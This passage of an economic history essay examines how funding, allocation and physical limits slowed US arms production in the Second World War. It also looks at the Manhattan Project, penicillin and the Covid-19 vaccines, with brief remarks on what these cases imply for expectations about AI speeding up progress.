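| 1942 | 18 | 48,000 | 27 |
| 1943 | 37 | 86,000 | 41 |
| 1944 | 38 | 96,000 | 50 |

The main obstacle to arms production shifted from funding to allocation and then to physical limits, though the three overlapped a good deal. In 1940, companies did not want to pay for arms factories that might stand empty a few years later. In 1941, many had workers and machines that could have helped but were using them to make cars and refrigerators. By 1942, the government had the money and legal power it needed, but the country was short of metal, machines and time.

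### Paying firms to build

After German forces overran France in June 1940, Britain placed large orders with American factories and Congress voted far more money for arms. Manufacturers still hesitated. Flynn and Schweikart (2023), in *United States Begins Mobilization for World War II*, attribute this to the Depression, which had led owners to expect weak demand after the war.

The government began by making investment cheaper. It offered low-interest loans and let companies write off a new defence plant against tax at 20% a year instead of 5%. A company could therefore deduct the whole cost within five years. Under the old rule this would have taken twenty, and the war orders would probably have stopped long before then.

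Contracts removed most of the remaining risk for companies. For most aircraft, the government repaid a company's audited costs and added a fee per plane, agreed in advance. The fees were modest, and by the end of the war the law limited them to 4%, but a company could hardly lose money. Hugh Rockoff (2016), in *The U.S. Economy in WWII as a Model for Coping with Climate Change*, compares the result to the California gold rush. A rich buyer had promised to take whatever people could produce, so they dropped their other work to produce it.

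For many of the largest projects, the government paid for the factory and let a company run it. Most American aircraft, tanks and ships came from new factories of this kind, the historian Mark Wilson told Jeremy Kahn for *World War II offers lessons—and warnings—for the coronavirus fight* (2020). Rockoff cites an estimate that public and private investors together spent about $29 billion on manufacturing buildings and equipment during the war, more than a quarter of 1940 GDP.

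Very little of this had turned into weapons when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, eighteen months after France fell. Field calculates that, adjusted for inflation, barely 5% of American defence spending between 1940 and the end of the war had taken place by then. Factories had finished only one in twelve of the aircraft they would eventually build. These figures understate the progress, because contractors were still building many of the new plants.

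### Taking steel away from cars

Defence spending also raised incomes, and many people bought cars. In 1939, the car industry used 18% of the country's steel, 80% of its rubber and 34% of its lead, according to Field's *World War II and the Growth of U.S. Potential Output* (2018). Car output rose rapidly in 1940 and 1941, so car makers were using more of these materials just as arms makers began to need them.

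In late 1940 Walter Reuther, a rising figure in the car workers' union, proposed that the whole car industry switch to making military aircraft. One company would make engines, another would make other parts and a third would assemble the planes, with workers sharing in management. The companies objected that even partial conversion would be inefficient. They wanted to make cars at full speed until war came and then convert everything at once. Rockoff thinks their argument was self-serving but had some logic, since a busy factory already has its workers and managers in place.

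From the summer of 1941, the US government ordered limits on the production of cars, lorries, refrigerators and other durable goods, and it later banned their production. The last civilian cars left the assembly lines in February 1942. Some factories could switch to similar products, as General Motors did when it began making army trucks. But Wilson calls it a myth that many factories retooled for weapons. If he is right, the ban probably helped more by releasing steel, rubber, engineers and skilled workers than by providing buildings.

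The historian David Edgerton told Kahn that most wartime procurement meant making more of what the armed forces were already buying, and that new technologies usually took so long to perfect that they arrived near the end of the war. The atomic bomb is the best-known example. Companies also built one another's designs under licence. For instance, Packard made Rolls-Royce aircraft engines and Studebaker made Pratt & Whitney ones.

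Edgerton was advising governments not to wait for new inventions in an emergency, but his point is also relevant to what slows production. Like the American artillery makers of the First World War, manufacturers in the Second World War had good designs and still needed years. Tyler Hacker (2025) notes in *How the Arsenal of Democracy Can Get Back On Its Feet* that prewar planners had expected mobilisation to take 18 months, but many items took two to three years to reach full production. Preparation helped. Winchester judged that its prewar discussions with the Army had saved a year in expanding production of the M1 rifle.

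### When every order is urgent

As orders outgrew supply, officials started using priority ratings to decide which to fill first. Each contract received a letter (A, B or C) and a number from 1 to 10, and a manufacturer had to complete its A-1 orders before its A-2 orders, and so on down the scale (Landon-Lane and Rockoff, *The Paradox of Planning*, 1996).

An official who gave a contract the top priority rating, A-1, could not be blamed if it ran late, so officials marked too many contracts A-1. Main contractors could also rate their orders to subcontractors, and they tended to choose A-1 too. In November 1941 the government split A-1 into ten grades, from A-1-a to A-1-j, and it later added higher ones, but each new top grade was soon overused as well.

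Suppose a mill can roll 100 tonnes of steel plate a month, and ten shipyards each need 20 tonnes to finish a ship. If only four orders carry the top rating, the mill fills those four and has 20 tonnes left for a fifth. If all ten carry it, the ratings give the mill no way to choose between them. It may send each yard 10 tonnes, in which case no yard can finish a ship, even though there was enough steel for five.

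The ratings system was weak because it ranked orders without limiting their total, and nobody was limiting the total by other means. Landon-Lane and Rockoff describe the A-1 rating as a mere "hunting license" for materials. In January 1942 President Roosevelt created the War Production Board to run the war economy, under Donald Nelson, an executive from the retailer Sears. But Nelson soon agreed to let the Army and Navy place orders without the Board's approval, partly because the Board had too few staff to examine them all.

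The Board then asked manufacturers for detailed reports on their contracts and stocks, so that it could decide how much of each material each firm could buy. This was more promising because it took the power to rate raw materials away from the contractors. But the Board still lacked the staff to handle the reports, and some of its officials opposed the plan.

### The feasibility dispute

Some economists at the Board thought the trouble began with the size of the military programme. Among them were Robert Nathan, who chaired the Board's Planning Committee, and Simon Kuznets, who led the committee's research and had pioneered the measurement of national income. They estimated how many people could work and how much those people could produce, then subtracted essential civilian needs to find how much would be left for the war.

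The Civilian Production Administration's *Minutes of the Planning Committee of the War Production Board* (1946) record the estimates that Nathan presented in February 1942. He expected national income to be $105–110 billion that year, of which the country could devote $40 billion to munitions and war construction. For 1943, he expected it could devote $60 billion out of about $125 billion. The plans for 1942 had totaled about $35 billion the previous December, but more ships, more aid to allies and more new factories had since raised them to $47 billion, above the $40 billion limit. Nelson decided to aim for $47 billion anyway.

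An impossible target risked more than late deliveries, because factories could start too many products at once and spread scarce parts across all of them, like the mill that supplied ten half-built ships. HistoryNet gives examples such as aircraft without spark plugs and warships without watertight hatches.

In September 1942 the economists set out their case in a thick report, which infuriated General Somervell, the head of Army supply. The two sides disagreed about whether the country could produce enough to invade Europe successfully in 1943, according to the Hoover Institution's review of Jim Lacey's *Keep From All Thoughtful Men*. Admiral Robinson, who ran naval procurement, and Robert Patterson, the Under Secretary of War, supported Somervell. Stacy May, another senior economist at the Board, supported Nathan and Kuznets.

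After two weeks of argument, the military accepted that its goals should not far exceed what the economy could produce. The Joint Chiefs of Staff cut the programme for 1943 from about $93 billion to about $80 billion. By then the Board had raised its estimate of the maximum to about $75 billion, so the new target was still slightly too high. Edelstein (2001), in *The size of the U.S. armed forces during World War II*, adds that the dispute led to a key decision about how many people to put in uniform.

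The economists' totals were fairly accurate. Their February estimates, which included construction, were $40 billion for 1942 and $60 billion for 1943. The United States produced just over $30 billion of finished munitions in 1942 and nearly $60 billion in 1943. The economists were less accurate about individual products. According to Ethan Ilzetzki's *Learning by Necessity* (2023), Nathan and Kuznets had doubted that the country could build the 50,000 planes Roosevelt called for in 1940. Factories built nearly twice that many in 1944 alone.

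Good analysis was valuable even without extra steel, because a smaller, better-balanced plan could produce more finished weapons than a larger one. But the economists had the essential numbers in February, and persuading the generals took another eight months.

### Dividing steel, copper and aluminium

As part of the settlement, Nelson agreed to a new system, the Controlled Materials Plan. Ferdinand Eberstadt, an investment banker who had joined the Board, designed it, and the Board announced it in November 1942. It covered only steel, copper and aluminium, and worked like this:

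1. Seven "claimant agencies", including the War Department, the Navy and the office for civilian supplies, told the Board how much of each metal they needed.
2. The Board compared their requests with the expected supply and gave each agency a monthly allotment.
3. Each agency cut its programme to fit and divided its allotment among its main contractors.
4. The contractors passed on shares to their subcontractors, using numbers that served as ration tickets.
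5. The mills filled orders that carried a valid number and reported their shipments to the Board.

Cheats risked a $10,000 fine and a year in prison.

In the shipyard example, the Navy would get tickets for 100 tonnes of plate, so it would have to choose five ships to finish and postpone the other five. The agencies still asked for more metal than the country could supply, but the Board could now turn down the excess before work began. Since most weapons needed at least one of the three metals, the Board expected that limiting the metals would also hold down demand for workers and everything else.

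Many historians have called this plan the turning point of American war production. The journalist Eliot Janeway, who wrote an influential early account, credited it with nearly doubling munitions output in 1943. Landon-Lane and Rockoff think it came too late to have had that effect. It began as a trial in April 1943 and became compulsory only in July, and Field dates the peak of mobilisation to that November.

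Aluminium is the clearest case. Output more than quadrupled between January 1941 and its peak in 1943, and Rockoff shows that the shortage was over by the time the plan took effect. The armed forces soon cut their aircraft orders because they were short of pilots. For a time the Army Air Force also evaded the plan by giving the Board one set of figures and its manufacturers another.

Landon-Lane and Rockoff suggest a simpler explanation for the surge of 1943. The government had ordered factories in 1941 and 1942, and they took a year or two to build. This fits the dates well, but the plan may still have played a smaller role, since the agencies may have started trimming their programmes when the Board announced it. Some historians also argue that landing craft would have gone without steel under the old system. But an allocation rule matters most during a shortage, and the worst metal shortages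 were already ending.

### Three years to a bomber an hour

Ford's plant at Willow Run, near Detroit, shows how long a new factory could take even under favorable conditions. The B-24 bomber was already flying, the government paid for the plant, and few companies knew as much as Ford about mass production. Ford broke ground in April 1941 and promised to build a bomber an hour.

The first complete bomber left Willow Run in September 1942, seventeen months after construction began. The plant had built only 56 by the end of that year, and critics were calling it "Will It Run?". It reached one bomber an hour in the spring of 1944, three years after construction began and several months after American mobilisation peaked.

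Some of the delay came from adapting the B-24 for mass production. Workers in California had been fitting many of its parts together by hand, so Ford had to redraw the plans with enough precision for the parts to be interchangeable. Ford then made steel dies, which press parts into shape quickly and accurately but take months to make. Meanwhile, the Army kept changing the bomber as it learned from combat, and a change could make a finished die useless.

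Ford also struggled to find and keep workers. Willow Run lay in farmland about 30 miles from Detroit, with little housing nearby, and rationing of tyres and petrol made the daily drive difficult. Many workers left soon after Ford trained them, and the armed forces drafted others.

Ford eventually moved some of the work to its other factories, where it could find workers more easily. The Army helped by accepting standard aircraft from the production line and making later changes at separate modification centres.

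Willow Run eventually built about 8,700 B-24s, nearly half of the total. A plant designed to build one bomber a day could probably have opened sooner, but it would have contributed far less in 1944.

### Whether the factories became more productive

Ilzetzki studied how aircraft factories coped when they received more orders than they seemed able to fill. He used the monthly reports that manufacturers had to send to the Army Air Force, covering 61 plants and 83 aircraft models. The reports record how many hours of labour went into the last plane finished each month and how much floor space each plant used.

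Officials may have sent more orders to plants that were already improving, so a link between orders and improvement isn't enough to show that the orders caused it. Ilzetzki finds signs of this, since plants that had built more planes than others had also been more productive over the previous twelve months. Traditional learning curves therefore probably overstate how much plants learn from practice.

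To get round this, he looked for changes in orders that were unrelated to how well a particular plant was doing. He divided aircraft into broad types, such as bombers, fighters, transports and trainers. He then predicted each production line's orders from the output of the same type at all other plants. Economists call such a predictor an instrument. It works if military strategy determined the mix of types, and the history supports that. For example, demand for transport planes rose sharply when the Allies prepared to invade Italy and fight across the Pacific islands.

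When orders rose by 1%, productivity rose by about a third of a percent within a year. If that held for much larger changes, a plant whose orders doubled would become about 26% more productive. The gain was 60–100% larger in plants that were already working closer to their limits, which Ilzetzki calls "learning by necessity". Those plants were more likely to replace hand-building with production lines, sent more work to subcontractors, and did better at keeping workers from quitting or staying at home.

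People under enough pressure can therefore find ways to loosen a physical limit. Longer hours explain little of the rise in output. The typical plant ran for about 52% of the hours in the week at the end of 1942, and then ran for fewer hours while its output kept rising.

But the industry's hours of work and floor space also grew about 2.5-fold from the start of 1942, while the number of planes delivered grew 3.5-fold. By that count, larger inputs account for most of the increase in output. Measuring output by weight allows for the bigger aircraft of later years. By that measure, productivity rose by roughly 250%, and better methods account for more than half of the increase in output. The true share is probably between these two estimates, because a bomber twice as heavy doesn't necessarily take twice as much work to build.

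Field (2023), in *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948*, found a much worse result for manufacturing as a whole. Total factor productivity had risen by about 3% a year from 1929 to 1941, but he found that it fell by 3.7% a year from 1941 to 1944. Over the whole period from 1941 to 1948, it fell by 1.4% a year.

Field's main explanation is that factories suddenly had to make unfamiliar things. He imagines an economy that makes only heavy bombers and switches from the B-24 to the larger B-29. The cost of a B-24 falls as workers gain experience. Then production stops while the factory changes its machines. The first B-29s are very expensive, but their cost then falls too. At almost any moment an observer would see costs falling, but the economy might be no better at making bombers by the end. Shortages made matters worse, because firms hoarded materials and stopped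 work whenever a part failed to arrive.

Field's wartime productivity figures depend on how new weapons are valued. A B-29 cost about three times as much as a B-24. If it was as useful as three B-24s, the price of bombing power did not change, but if it was only as useful as two, the price rose by half. There was no market to establish the weapons' relative value, and munitions made up about 40% of manufacturing in 1944. Field relies more on comparing 1941 with 1948, when factories mostly made civilian goods. That comparison is also partly affected by the large stock of specialised wartime machinery, which had lost much of its use by 1948. The economist Robert Gordon, however, believes that the war raised productivity permanently.

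Ilzetzki and Field could both be right. Ilzetzki compares aircraft plants with one another, so his result doesn't include what the country lost when thousands of other firms changed products. Either way, the government cared much more about getting weapons quickly than about efficiency. It added so many workers and machines that output would have risen even if productivity had fallen.

### Shortages, and what civilians gave up

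The rubber shortage was probably the most serious. Japan's conquests in Asia cut off most of the natural supply, and by 1945 Americans were using only 14% as much natural rubber as in 1941. The government rationed tyres, and then rationed petrol to make people drive less. Families also searched their homes for old mats and tyres, but Rockoff thinks this did more for morale than for supply.

A new synthetic rubber industry ended the shortage. German chemists had already invented the material, and Standard Oil had worked out how to make it in bulk, but tyre companies had declined to invest before the war because natural rubber was cheap. In September 1942 a government committee chose which type to produce. Standard Oil had a plant making one of the main ingredients by May 1943, and by 1944 synthetic rubber had made up for the missing imports. A decision to fund production in 1939 could have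 prevented much of the shortage.

Oil was short in the north-east because German submarines were sinking the tankers that brought it from Texas, so the government paid for a pipeline. It awarded the contracts in July 1942, and oil was flowing by the following February. A pipeline is much simpler to build than a bomber plant, and officials had removed legal obstacles. The Justice Department had been suing the pipeline companies, which faced a possible $1.5 billion penalty. It settled on mild terms after the companies said they could not build while the suit was pending.

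Americans gave up less than one might expect. *Reflections on Alexander Field's The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization* (Rockoff, 2025) reports that total consumer spending, adjusted for inflation, was higher in every year of the war than in 1940. The official figures probably overstate how well civilians lived, because no one could buy a new car and manufacturers evaded price controls by lowering quality or dropping their cheapest lines. But civilians ate well, and ate more meat than before the war.

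Rockoff asks whether a government could mobilise in the same way against climate change. He thinks the war shows that a rich country can build very large projects quickly if it pays enough and removes legal obstacles. But except for the atomic bomb, the projects he describes used known technology, so they are weak evidence about work that first needs an invention. He also accepts Field's finding that productivity fell, and argues that it strengthens the comparison, because if the United States managed without a productivity miracle, another country with enough money and determination could perhaps do something similar.

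### The conditions that made it possible

In 1939, 11.3% of the US labour force was unemployed and another 5.9% had jobs in government relief programmes. By 1944 unemployment had fallen to 1.2%. Much of the war effort could therefore come from extra work, which is one reason civilians could keep consuming so much.

The Soviet Union redirected production on a large scale without idle capacity to draw on. Germany invaded in June 1941 and overran much of the country's industry, and the Soviet government moved about 1,500 large factories east within months. Even so, the country built about 25,000 aircraft in 1942, compared with Germany's 15,000. The economic historian Mark Harrison estimates that defence took about three-fifths of Soviet output that year. Civilians suffered severe hunger as a result. A government can therefore redirect production without idle capacity, but it has to take far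 more away from other uses.

Idle factories may also have mattered less than idle workers. Rockoff points out that American unemployment had already fallen to an average of 6% in 1941, and that reopening a closed plant means finding a new workforce. By 1943 many plants, including Willow Run, could not find enough workers.

People accepted wartime sacrifices because they shared an aim. Politicians had fought over a federal deficit of 2.8% of GDP before the war, but they accepted deficits of more than a fifth of GDP during it. Unions promised not to strike, employers promised not to lock workers out, and companies paid tax of up to 90% on excess profits. Much of this cooperation ended with the war. A wave of strikes followed Japan's surrender, and price controls soon collapsed. Rockoff doubts that a threat without a human enemy could produce the same agreement.

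The government also had legal powers that it rarely holds in peacetime. It could ban civilian products such as cars, ration metals, freeze wages and prices, and seize companies where strikes stopped production. It combined these powers with generous contracts, which promised a safe profit and so gave companies a reason to make tanks well.

Finally, the United States could make its own machine tools, such as the lathes, presses and milling machines that cut and shape metal parts. Every new arms factory needed them, as did the factories that made machine tools. Before Pearl Harbor, they were almost the only goods the government rationed. American toolmakers raised annual sales from about $200 million in 1939 to about $1.3 billion in 1942, a year before munitions output peaked. A country that had to import machine tools would have had to wait for foreign suppliers, many of them in countries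 that were also at war.

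## How the atomic bomb, penicillin and Covid-19 vaccines got their resources

American factories in the Second World War mostly made things engineers already knew how to build. The atomic bomb, penicillin and the Covid-19 vaccines began with new science, so they are better evidence of what happens between a discovery and its use. The table lists the main obstacles at each stage, though the stages overlapped.

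| Stage | Atomic bomb | Penicillin | Covid-19 vaccines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | 1938–41: knowledge and funding | 1928–40: knowledge and funding | January 2020: hardly any |
| Testing | 1942–45: physical (too little uranium-235 and plutonium) | 1941–43: physical and allocation (too little of the drug) | March–December 2020: waiting for infections |
| Building capacity | 1942–45: physical and allocation | 1941–44: knowledge, funding and physical | 2020–21: funding, then physical |
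| Delivery | August 1945: hardly any | 1943–45: allocation | From December 2020: allocation, then slow adoption |

A lack of knowledge is a separate obstacle from the three limits. A government can't order a product that nobody knows how to make, though it can pay for research.

### Where the bomb's two billion dollars went

In December 1938 two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, split uranium atoms. Each split releases energy and neutrons, which can split more atoms, so physicists soon suspected that a chain reaction could power a bomb. The American government did not make its first grant, of $6,000, until February 1940, according to *The Manhattan Project*, a US Department of Energy history (Gosling, 2010).

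A shortage of material, as well as money, held up basic physics research on the bomb. The most promising explosive was uranium-235, which makes up about 1 in 140 atoms of natural uranium. In 1940 physicists didn't know whether it could sustain the very fast chain reaction that a bomb needs. They couldn't do the experiments to find out without enriched samples, and one separating instrument of the time would have taken 27,000 years to produce a gram.

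In July 1941 a British committee calculated that about ten kilograms of uranium-235 would be enough for a bomb, which could be ready in roughly two years. President Roosevelt approved the bomb's development in January 1942. By that spring, Gosling writes, the project had plenty of money but too little time. The first test explosion came in July 1945, three and a half years after Roosevelt's approval.

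Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* gives the spending up to the end of 1945:

| Item | $ million | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee (mainly uranium plants) | 1,188 | 63% |
| Hanford, Washington (plutonium plant) | 390 | 21% |
| Special operating materials | 103 | 5% |
| Los Alamos, New Mexico (bomb design) | 74 | 4% |
| Other research and development | 70 | 4% |
| Government overhead | 37 | 2% |
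| Heavy water plants | 27 | 1% |
| Total | 1,890 | 100% |

The two production sites took 84% of the money, while Los Alamos and other research together took 8%. The research share probably understates how much of the work was thinking, because engineers also had to design the plants. At Y-12, one of the uranium plants, builders worked faster than draughtsmen could supply blueprints, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Faster design would have helped there, although the site was also short of skilled workers.

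At its peak, the Manhattan Project took about 0.4% of GDP and 1% of federal spending, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*. The report dates the peak to 1946, but Brookings gives 1944, which fits better with the Nuclear Secrecy Blog's finding that the construction workforce peaked early that year. Epoch AI estimates that the same share of GDP today would be about $122 billion a year, and uses that figure to judge proposals for an AI "Manhattan Project".

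The bomb therefore took only about 1% of US defence spending in 1944, but it cost far more than anyone had expected. In November 1941 a scientific committee thought that separating enough uranium would cost $50–100 million. The Congressional Research Service puts the original official estimate for the project at about $148 million and the final cost, up to 1946, at $2.2 billion, about 15 times as much. Few projects survive such an overrun, but this one had the president's support, and in February 1944 congressional leaders gave the War Department almost unlimited funding while knowing hardly anything about the work.

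Other countries had much of the same knowledge. British scientists had done important early theory, but Britain couldn't spare the resources for a full programme while it was fighting for survival. Japan's project lost priority as shortages worsened. Scientists in Germany had discovered fission, but the government never settled on a coherent strategy, and the country was little nearer to a bomb in 1945 than in 1939. These cases suggest that theory alone was not enough, though Germany failed at least partly because of poor organisation.

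### Silver coils and second-hand machine tools

Y-12 separated uranium with enormous electromagnets, whose coils needed thousands of tons of copper. The armed forces also needed copper for shells. Silver conducts electricity even better, so the Army asked to borrow some from the Treasury's vaults. The first estimate was about 6,000 tons, and the loan eventually reached about 14,700. According to Y-12's *Our Hidden Past*, the Treasury got all but 67 tons back after the war.

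Using silver in place of copper at Y-12 is a good example of the clever workarounds that optimists about AI expect. It removed the copper shortage there without taking copper from anyone else, but it worked because the government already owned a huge stock of unused silver.

Most other materials had to come from suppliers with competing orders. The Manhattan District (1947), the Army organisation that ran the project, recorded in detail how it got them. In July 1942 the project received a priority rating of AA-3, the same as other war construction. The military was reserving higher ratings for landing craft, aircraft, rubber and high-octane fuel, and an ordinary rating also helped to hide the project's importance.

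That September the District gained the power to put AAA, the highest rating, on individual orders that couldn't be filled in time otherwise. Early in 1943, for example, it wanted $5 million of equipment from General Electric, but 80% of the company's orders already carried AA-1. The District raised its order to AAA and got the equipment on time. The project's general rating rose to AA-2X in March 1943 and AA-1 in July 1944.

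The District used the AAA rating for only about $77 million of orders in three and a half years, or about 4% of the project's cost. Even so, in the five months from October 1944, the District placed 41% of all AAA orders in the country by value. The rating probably stayed effective because so few orders carried it, whereas the A-1 rating had become nearly useless in 1941 through overuse.

The District also bought used machine tools, acquiring about 4,000 over the whole project along with 5,000 new ones. When Los Alamos needed 70 machine tools in early 1944, manufacturers quoted delivery times of four to six months. District staff learned that the Navy was cancelling aircraft contracts at the Brewster factory on Long Island, so they posted an officer there to stop anyone else from removing the factory's tools, and had Army trucks waiting.

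According to the District's history, the project could not have succeeded without top priority. The people who handled its priorities had a motive to believe this, but the General Electric order suggests they were at least partly right. The project was also lucky that about 1,200 tons of high-grade uranium ore were already in storage on Staten Island in New York, far more than the 150 tons it expected to need by mid-1944.

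### Building rival processes at the same time

In early 1942 nobody knew which method would produce enough material for a bomb, because each one had a serious unsolved problem:

- Gaseous diffusion pumps uranium gas through barriers full of microscopic holes, which the lighter atoms pass slightly more easily. Chemists could not yet make a suitable barrier.
- Electromagnetic separation bends a beam of charged atoms in a magnetic field. It worked in the laboratory but produced tiny amounts.
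- Centrifuges spin the gas to separate heavier atoms from lighter ones. Engineers thought they might need tens of thousands of them.
- A reactor could turn ordinary uranium into plutonium, another possible explosive, but nobody had yet built a working reactor.

In June 1942 Roosevelt approved a report that named four possible production methods. It recommended giving the highest priority to the plants that looked most promising and would take the least from other urgent programmes. The Army dropped one method, the centrifuge, in late 1942, but built plants for the other three (gaseous diffusion, electromagnetic separation and plutonium) at the same time. In 1944 it added a plant for thermal diffusion, which separates uranium between hot and cold pipes, although a government committee had decided in 1940 that this method was not worth pursuing.

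Suppose four methods each have a 50% chance of working in time, independently of one another. Backing all four at once, instead of just one, raises the chance of success from 50% to 94%. Trying them one after another would eventually give the same chance, but might take four times as long.

Relying on one method would have been risky even with expert advice. The British committee had recommended gaseous diffusion and dismissed the other methods. But the uranium in the Hiroshima bomb got its final enrichment in the electromagnetic plant, and the Nagasaki bomb used plutonium. If the Army had built only what the committee recommended, it probably would not have had a bomb by August 1945.

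A planner who knew in advance which plants would work could have saved hundreds of millions of dollars. Better analysis could have provided some of that knowledge, but the rest required building things. Los Alamos originally planned to set off plutonium by firing one piece into another in a gun barrel. In 1944 it tested samples from a pilot reactor at Oak Ridge and found that reactor-made plutonium would start its chain reaction too early and blow itself apart. Physicists had suspected this, but they couldn't measure it until a reactor had made enough plutonium. The laboratory had to switch to a much more difficult design.

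### Penicillin from 1928 to 1944

Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin in London in 1928, when a mould killed the bacteria in one of his dishes, but a team at Oxford began intensive research only in 1939. Fleming couldn't purify the drug, which broke down easily, and hardly anyone paid for further attempts. A lack of factories had little to do with the delay. Better thinking might have saved several of these years, so this part of the story supports people who expect AI to speed up progress a lot.

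After the Oxford team showed that penicillin cured infected mice, supply became the obstacle. The scientists grew the mould in bedpans and recovered the drug from patients' urine, according to a biology textbook from Macmillan, but still couldn't make enough. British industry was busy with the war, so in July 1941 the scientists took the problem to a US Department of Agriculture laboratory in Peoria, Illinois, where researchers already knew a great deal about fermentation. USDA's *Penicillin Opening the Era of Antibiotics* records that work began the day after the Oxford scientists arrived.

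The most important advances in Peoria were scientific. The researchers fed the mould corn-steep liquor, a cheap by-product of corn processing, and it grew much faster. They also found a far more productive strain on a rotten melon from a local market. The third advance was deep-tank fermentation. Until then the mould had grown only on the surface of a liquid, so output depended on how many shallow containers a factory could fill. In a deep tank that is constantly stirred and has air pumped through it, the mould grows throughout the liquid.

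In March 1944 Pfizer opened a penicillin plant in a converted ice factory in Brooklyn, with 14 tanks of 9,000 gallons each, according to National Geographic's *How World War II put penicillin into every pharmacy*. Together the tanks could hold about 480,000 litres. Matching that volume would have taken about 2.4 million flasks, each filled with a fifth of a litre.

Shao (2024), in a student study of how companies came to mass-produce penicillin, argues that the US government's role was indispensable. The Agriculture Department contributed the fermentation research, the Office of Scientific Research and Development connected laboratories with companies, and the War Production Board handled factories and supplies. The government built some penicillin plants itself and offered tax write-offs on others, much as it had for aircraft. Companies could count on the armed forces to buy the drug. They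 also invested a good deal of their own money.

Some companies had hesitated to build new fermentation plants because chemists were trying to make penicillin artificially, and their success might have made the plants worthless. Rapid scientific progress can therefore discourage people from building factories, and this could happen more often if AI keeps producing better designs.

American penicillin output rose from 21 billion units in 1943 to 1,633 billion in 1944 and 7,052 billion in 1945, according to HistoryNet. If a course of treatment took a million units, that would have treated 21,000 people in 1943 and about 7 million in 1945.

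New ideas and new factories made each other more valuable in penicillin production, so people on both sides of the argument about AI can use these numbers. Peoria had a good process well before 1944, but many patients had to wait until companies built the tanks, which fits the claim that physical capacity limits the benefit of a discovery. But output grew more than 300-fold in two years, which could hardly have happened without better strains and deep tanks, which let each plant make far more of the drug.

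Penicillin had to be rationed at first. From mid-1943 the War Production Board controlled the supply and gave most of it to the armed forces. A committee headed by Chester Keefer, a Boston doctor, decided which civilians could have some of the rest. Pharmacies could not sell the drug freely until March 1945.

### A vaccine designed in two days

Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus in January 2020. Two days later, the American company Moderna and US government scientists had finalised the design of their vaccine. The first volunteer received it on 16 March, and American regulators authorised it on 18 December. Designing the vaccine instantly would have saved less than 1% of the eleven months between the sequence's publication and authorisation.

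Testing took most of the time. In the largest early trial, Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech gave about 43,000 volunteers either their vaccine or a placebo and waited for some to catch Covid-19. By November, 170 had caught it, only 8 of whom had received the vaccine. More volunteers would have produced an answer sooner, so part of the delay depended on resources. But American regulators also wanted about two months of safety data after the second dose, a wait that greater intelligence could not have shortened.

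Researchers might have tested vaccines faster by deliberately infecting vaccinated volunteers. Many people objected on ethical grounds, and researchers didn't begin the first deliberate-infection study of Covid-19 until 2021. The obstacle was a rule about acceptable risk, which a society could have changed without building anything.

### Paying for factories before the trials end

Companies normally wait for a vaccine to pass its trials before they build large factories for it, so mass vaccination starts at least six months after approval. In 2020 many governments signed contracts before approval, and so took on part of the risk that the factories would be useless.

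Suppose five vaccines each have a one-in-five chance of success, and a factory for each costs $500 million. A company that builds its factory before the trial results has an 80% chance of wasting its money. A government that pays for all five spends $2.5 billion and gets, on average, one useful factory six months early. The Army built several uranium plants for a similar reason.

Castillo, Ahuja and colleagues (2021) estimated the value of such capacity in *Market design to accelerate COVID-19 vaccine supply*. They assumed that the pandemic cost the world $1 trillion a month in lost output, health and education, so ending it a day sooner would have been worth about $33 billion. They then calculated the benefit over two years from different amounts of capacity, with half available in January 2021 and the rest in April. They measured capacity in courses, where a course is the full set of doses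 one person needs.

| Capacity (billion courses a year) | Benefit ($ trillion) | Months to vaccinate 70% of people in rich countries | Months to vaccinate 70% of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.5 | 31.5 | 66.0 |
| 2 | 15.0 | 16.5 | 33.7 |
| 3 | 17.4 | 11.5 | 23.0 |
| 4 | 18.8 | 9.0 | 17.6 |
| 5 | 19.7 | 7.5 | 14.4 |

Castillo and colleagues' best guess was that existing capacity was 3 billion vaccine courses. At that capacity, each course was worth about $5,800 on average. Another billion courses of annual capacity would have been worth $989 billion if it had started in April 2021, or $576 billion if it had started in July. That is $576–989 per course, while governments were paying companies $6–40. Companies therefore stood to gain far less from expanding capacity than society did.

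Ordinary purchase contracts could make this worse. A company that has sold 100 million courses is paid the same whether it builds a large factory and delivers in one year or a small one and delivers in four, and the small one costs less. Castillo and colleagues therefore advised governments to pay for dedicated capacity as well as doses. Dedicated capacity can also help other buyers, because orders are filled faster and those waiting get their doses sooner.

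Alex Tabarrok, one of the co-authors, complained in *Market Design to Accelerate Vaccine Supply* (Marginal Revolution, 2021) that governments had spent trillions on supporting their economies and perhaps $20 billion on vaccines. He was defending his own group's advice to governments, but the gap is so large that a lack of funding seems very likely to explain at least some of the capacity missing in 2020.

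It is less clear that more money could have quickly produced more vaccine by 2021. Some commentators thought manufacturers were already using all the capacity they could. Castillo and colleagues replied that governments should invite bids to find out, but they didn't show that companies could have built another billion courses of capacity by July. They also warned of shortages of glass vials, bioreactors and the fatty particles that carry some vaccines into cells. Governments could have eased these physical limits by paying suppliers earlier. Each vaccine depended on a long supply chain, so production was less simple than a Project Syndicate commentary had expected in April 2020. It had predicted a much simpler task than in the Second World War because the country needed only a few critical goods, which was true only of the finished products.

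Later events suggest that the model overstated how much capacity affects worldwide vaccination. In the model, making 5 billion courses a year gets 70% of the world vaccinated by early 2022. Manufacturers made roughly 11 billion doses in 2021, enough for about 5.5 billion two-dose courses, but fewer than two-thirds of people had completed a first course by the end of 2022. Many of the doses were made late in 2021, rich countries used many as boosters, some health services struggled to deliver what they received, and many people didn't want the vaccine.

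### Who received the first doses

Rich countries got Covid-19 vaccines first, mainly because they had signed a disproportionate share of the early contracts with manufacturers. Castillo and colleagues projected from those contracts that reaching 70% of the world's population would take about twice as long as reaching 70% of people in rich countries. By June 2022, only 13% of people in the poorest countries had completed a first course of vaccination.

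COVAX, an international programme to share vaccines, aimed to deliver 2 billion doses in 2021 but did not reach 1 billion until January 2022. It had relied heavily on the Serum Institute of India, a large vaccine manufacturer. In the spring of 2021, India restricted the institute's exports to deal with its own outbreak. The factory was still running, so the limit came from how doses were allocated, as it did when Britain decided which cargo its ships should carry.

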